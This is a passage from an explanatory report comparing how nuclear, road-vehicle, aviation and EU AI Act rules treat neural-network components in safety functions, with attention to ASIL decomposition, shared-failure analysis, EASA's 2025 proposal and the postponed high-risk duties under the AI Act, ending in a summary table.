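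This guidance is voluntary, and the agencies are concerned with attackers as well as accidents. A one-way link prevents a faulty model, or an attacker who has taken over the model, from disturbing the plant.

### Road vehicles and the splitting of integrity levels

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Requirements marked QM need only ordinary quality management. Developing a neural network to ASIL D is hard for the reasons already given, so designers look for ways to rely on it less.

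ISO 26262 lets designers split a safety requirement between two elements, which is called decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can be split into ASIL B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Suppose a car has an ASIL D requirement not to brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there. The designers might use a learned camera detector and a conventional radar program, and allow hard braking only if both report an obstacle. Either one can prevent a false stop by itself, and the designers may be able to develop each to ASIL B.

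The standard accepts less evidence for each element because both must fail before the car brakes falsely. If one fault can make both report a phantom obstacle, the lower requirement is no longer justified, and a hazard that called for ASIL D is covered by only ASIL B evidence. The fault might be a dip in a shared power supply or an error in a map that both programs use. Designers therefore have to analyse dependent failures before they can claim decomposition. Two copies of one network would fail this analysis. Decomposition also does not change the original targets for random hardware failures.

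In this example, requiring both detectors to agree makes false braking less likely but missed braking more likely, because either detector can block a needed stop. The designers have to treat "must brake for a real obstacle" as a separate requirement, and pairing the detectors this way does not help meet it.

Splitting ASIL D into D and QM is the most attractive option for a learned component. The conventional element has to meet the whole requirement to the highest level, and the safety argument relies very little on the network. A learned driver with a verified monitor uses this split, which works only where a simple monitor can recognise the danger.

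When no such monitor exists, developers need evidence about the network itself. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes how to gather it. Developers derive the learned component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, set requirements for the data, analyse the causes of possible errors, test the result, and assemble an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also plan how to watch the component after release. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues before it has the full agreement needed for a standard. Developers don't have to follow it unless a regulator or customer requires it.

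Binding rules vary more by jurisdiction than standards do. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government does not approve automated driving systems before sale, although some states, including California, require permits. NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls, as it did over Waymo and the school buses. European authorities must approve a vehicle type before manufacturers can sell it. An American regulator can therefore learn about a defect from vehicles already on the road, which no nuclear regulator would accept for a trip system.

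### Aviation

For large aircraft, the binding rule is close to the nuclear one and in some ways stricter. European and American regulations require that any catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the second requirement explicit in its rule on aircraft systems in 2024. A designer can't meet that requirement by showing that the single failure happens less than once in a billion hours.

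Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a single failure to include any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. If two networks trained on the same data can fail together and cause a crash, the applicant has to explain why this does not break the single-failure rule. For conventional software, the explanation relies mostly on the development process. Regulators treat a programming mistake as a development error and require the most rigorous development where an error could be catastrophic. There is no equally accepted process for learned components.

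Aircraft designers can also divide the assurance burden between independent elements. Under the industry guideline ARP4754, if two independent functions would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, designers may develop one at the highest level, A, and the other no lower than C, or both at B. A learned component serving as one of these functions would therefore need substantial evidence of its own, even if the other were developed at level A. The road-vehicle standard, by contrast, lets the second element drop to QM.

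EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Consultation ran until February 2026, and the proposal is not binding until EASA adopts a decision. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The specifications call for assurance of the learning process and the data, and for attention to how people will use the system. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

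A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a process standard for the same purpose (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe). The standard focuses on components that developers train before use and then freeze. After several delays, it was still a draft in 2025. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap similarly distinguishes learned components, which stay fixed, from learning ones, which change in service. It recommends starting with low-risk uses.

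### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is binding but applies unevenly across these industries. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law. So can a system used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A learned component in a nuclear plant might fall under electricity supply, in which case the Act would apply in addition to the nuclear regulator's requirements.

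The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For critical infrastructure, developers generally assess their own compliance. The Act mentions backups and other redundancy as ways to achieve robustness, but does not require developers to show that a backup fails independently. A pair of identical networks might therefore meet the Act's robustness requirement but fail a nuclear or aviation review.

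The Act mostly does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Lawmakers left them to the existing rules on vehicle and aircraft approval, which the European Commission must amend taking the Act's requirements into account. EASA's proposal is partly a response to this.

An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. As of October 2026, no developer has to meet these duties yet.

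### Where the industries disagree

Regulators disagree most clearly about defects that redundant channels share. American nuclear policy treats a shared software defect more leniently than a single failure, because regulators judged such defects unlikely in carefully developed software. In aviation, failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic. The aviation rule seems safer to adopt for a neural network whose developers expect it to make errors.

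The industries also disagree about whether to quantify risk. The three nuclear regulators see no way to quantify the failure probability of an AI component and prefer to rely on the equipment around it. Road-vehicle developers using ISO 21448 set a numerical target for the remaining risk and try to show they have met it. Each approach suits its industry. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to produce much data, but a device as simple as a pressure switch can often detect them. Driverless cars encounter pedestrians all day, which produces data, but no simple device can recognise every pedestrian.

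The safe response to a component failure also differs between industries. A reactor can shut down and a car can usually stop, but an aircraft in cruise has to keep flying. This helps explain why EASA is starting with systems that leave a person in charge, while some road regulators already permit driverless vehicles.

| Sector | What a learned component may do | Evidence asked for | Treatment of shared failure |
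|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Advise, monitor equipment and, in a research reactor, help control power; no general ban on safety functions, but no clear route to approval | Proof of non-interference, or limits and backups that conventional engineering can justify; full qualification if the component receives credit | Separation and diversity; US rules analyse shared digital defects outside the design basis |
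| Industrial functional safety | Act outside the safety function; act within it if developers can show the needed properties | IEC 61508 evidence where it applies; extra methods for Class II technology | Estimate of common-cause failures; independence between control and protection |
| Road vehicles | Drive the vehicle, subject to local approval or permits | Safety argument covering data, testing, remaining risk and operation after release | Analysis of dependent failures before designers split an ASIL |
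| Aviation | Assist or work with people under EASA's proposal; more autonomy later | Assurance of data and learning as well as the usual system safety assessment | Failures not shown to be independent count as a single failure, which must not be catastrophic |
| EU AI Act | Serve as a safety component if it meets the high-risk duties, once these apply | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness | Redundancy mentioned, but no test of independence |
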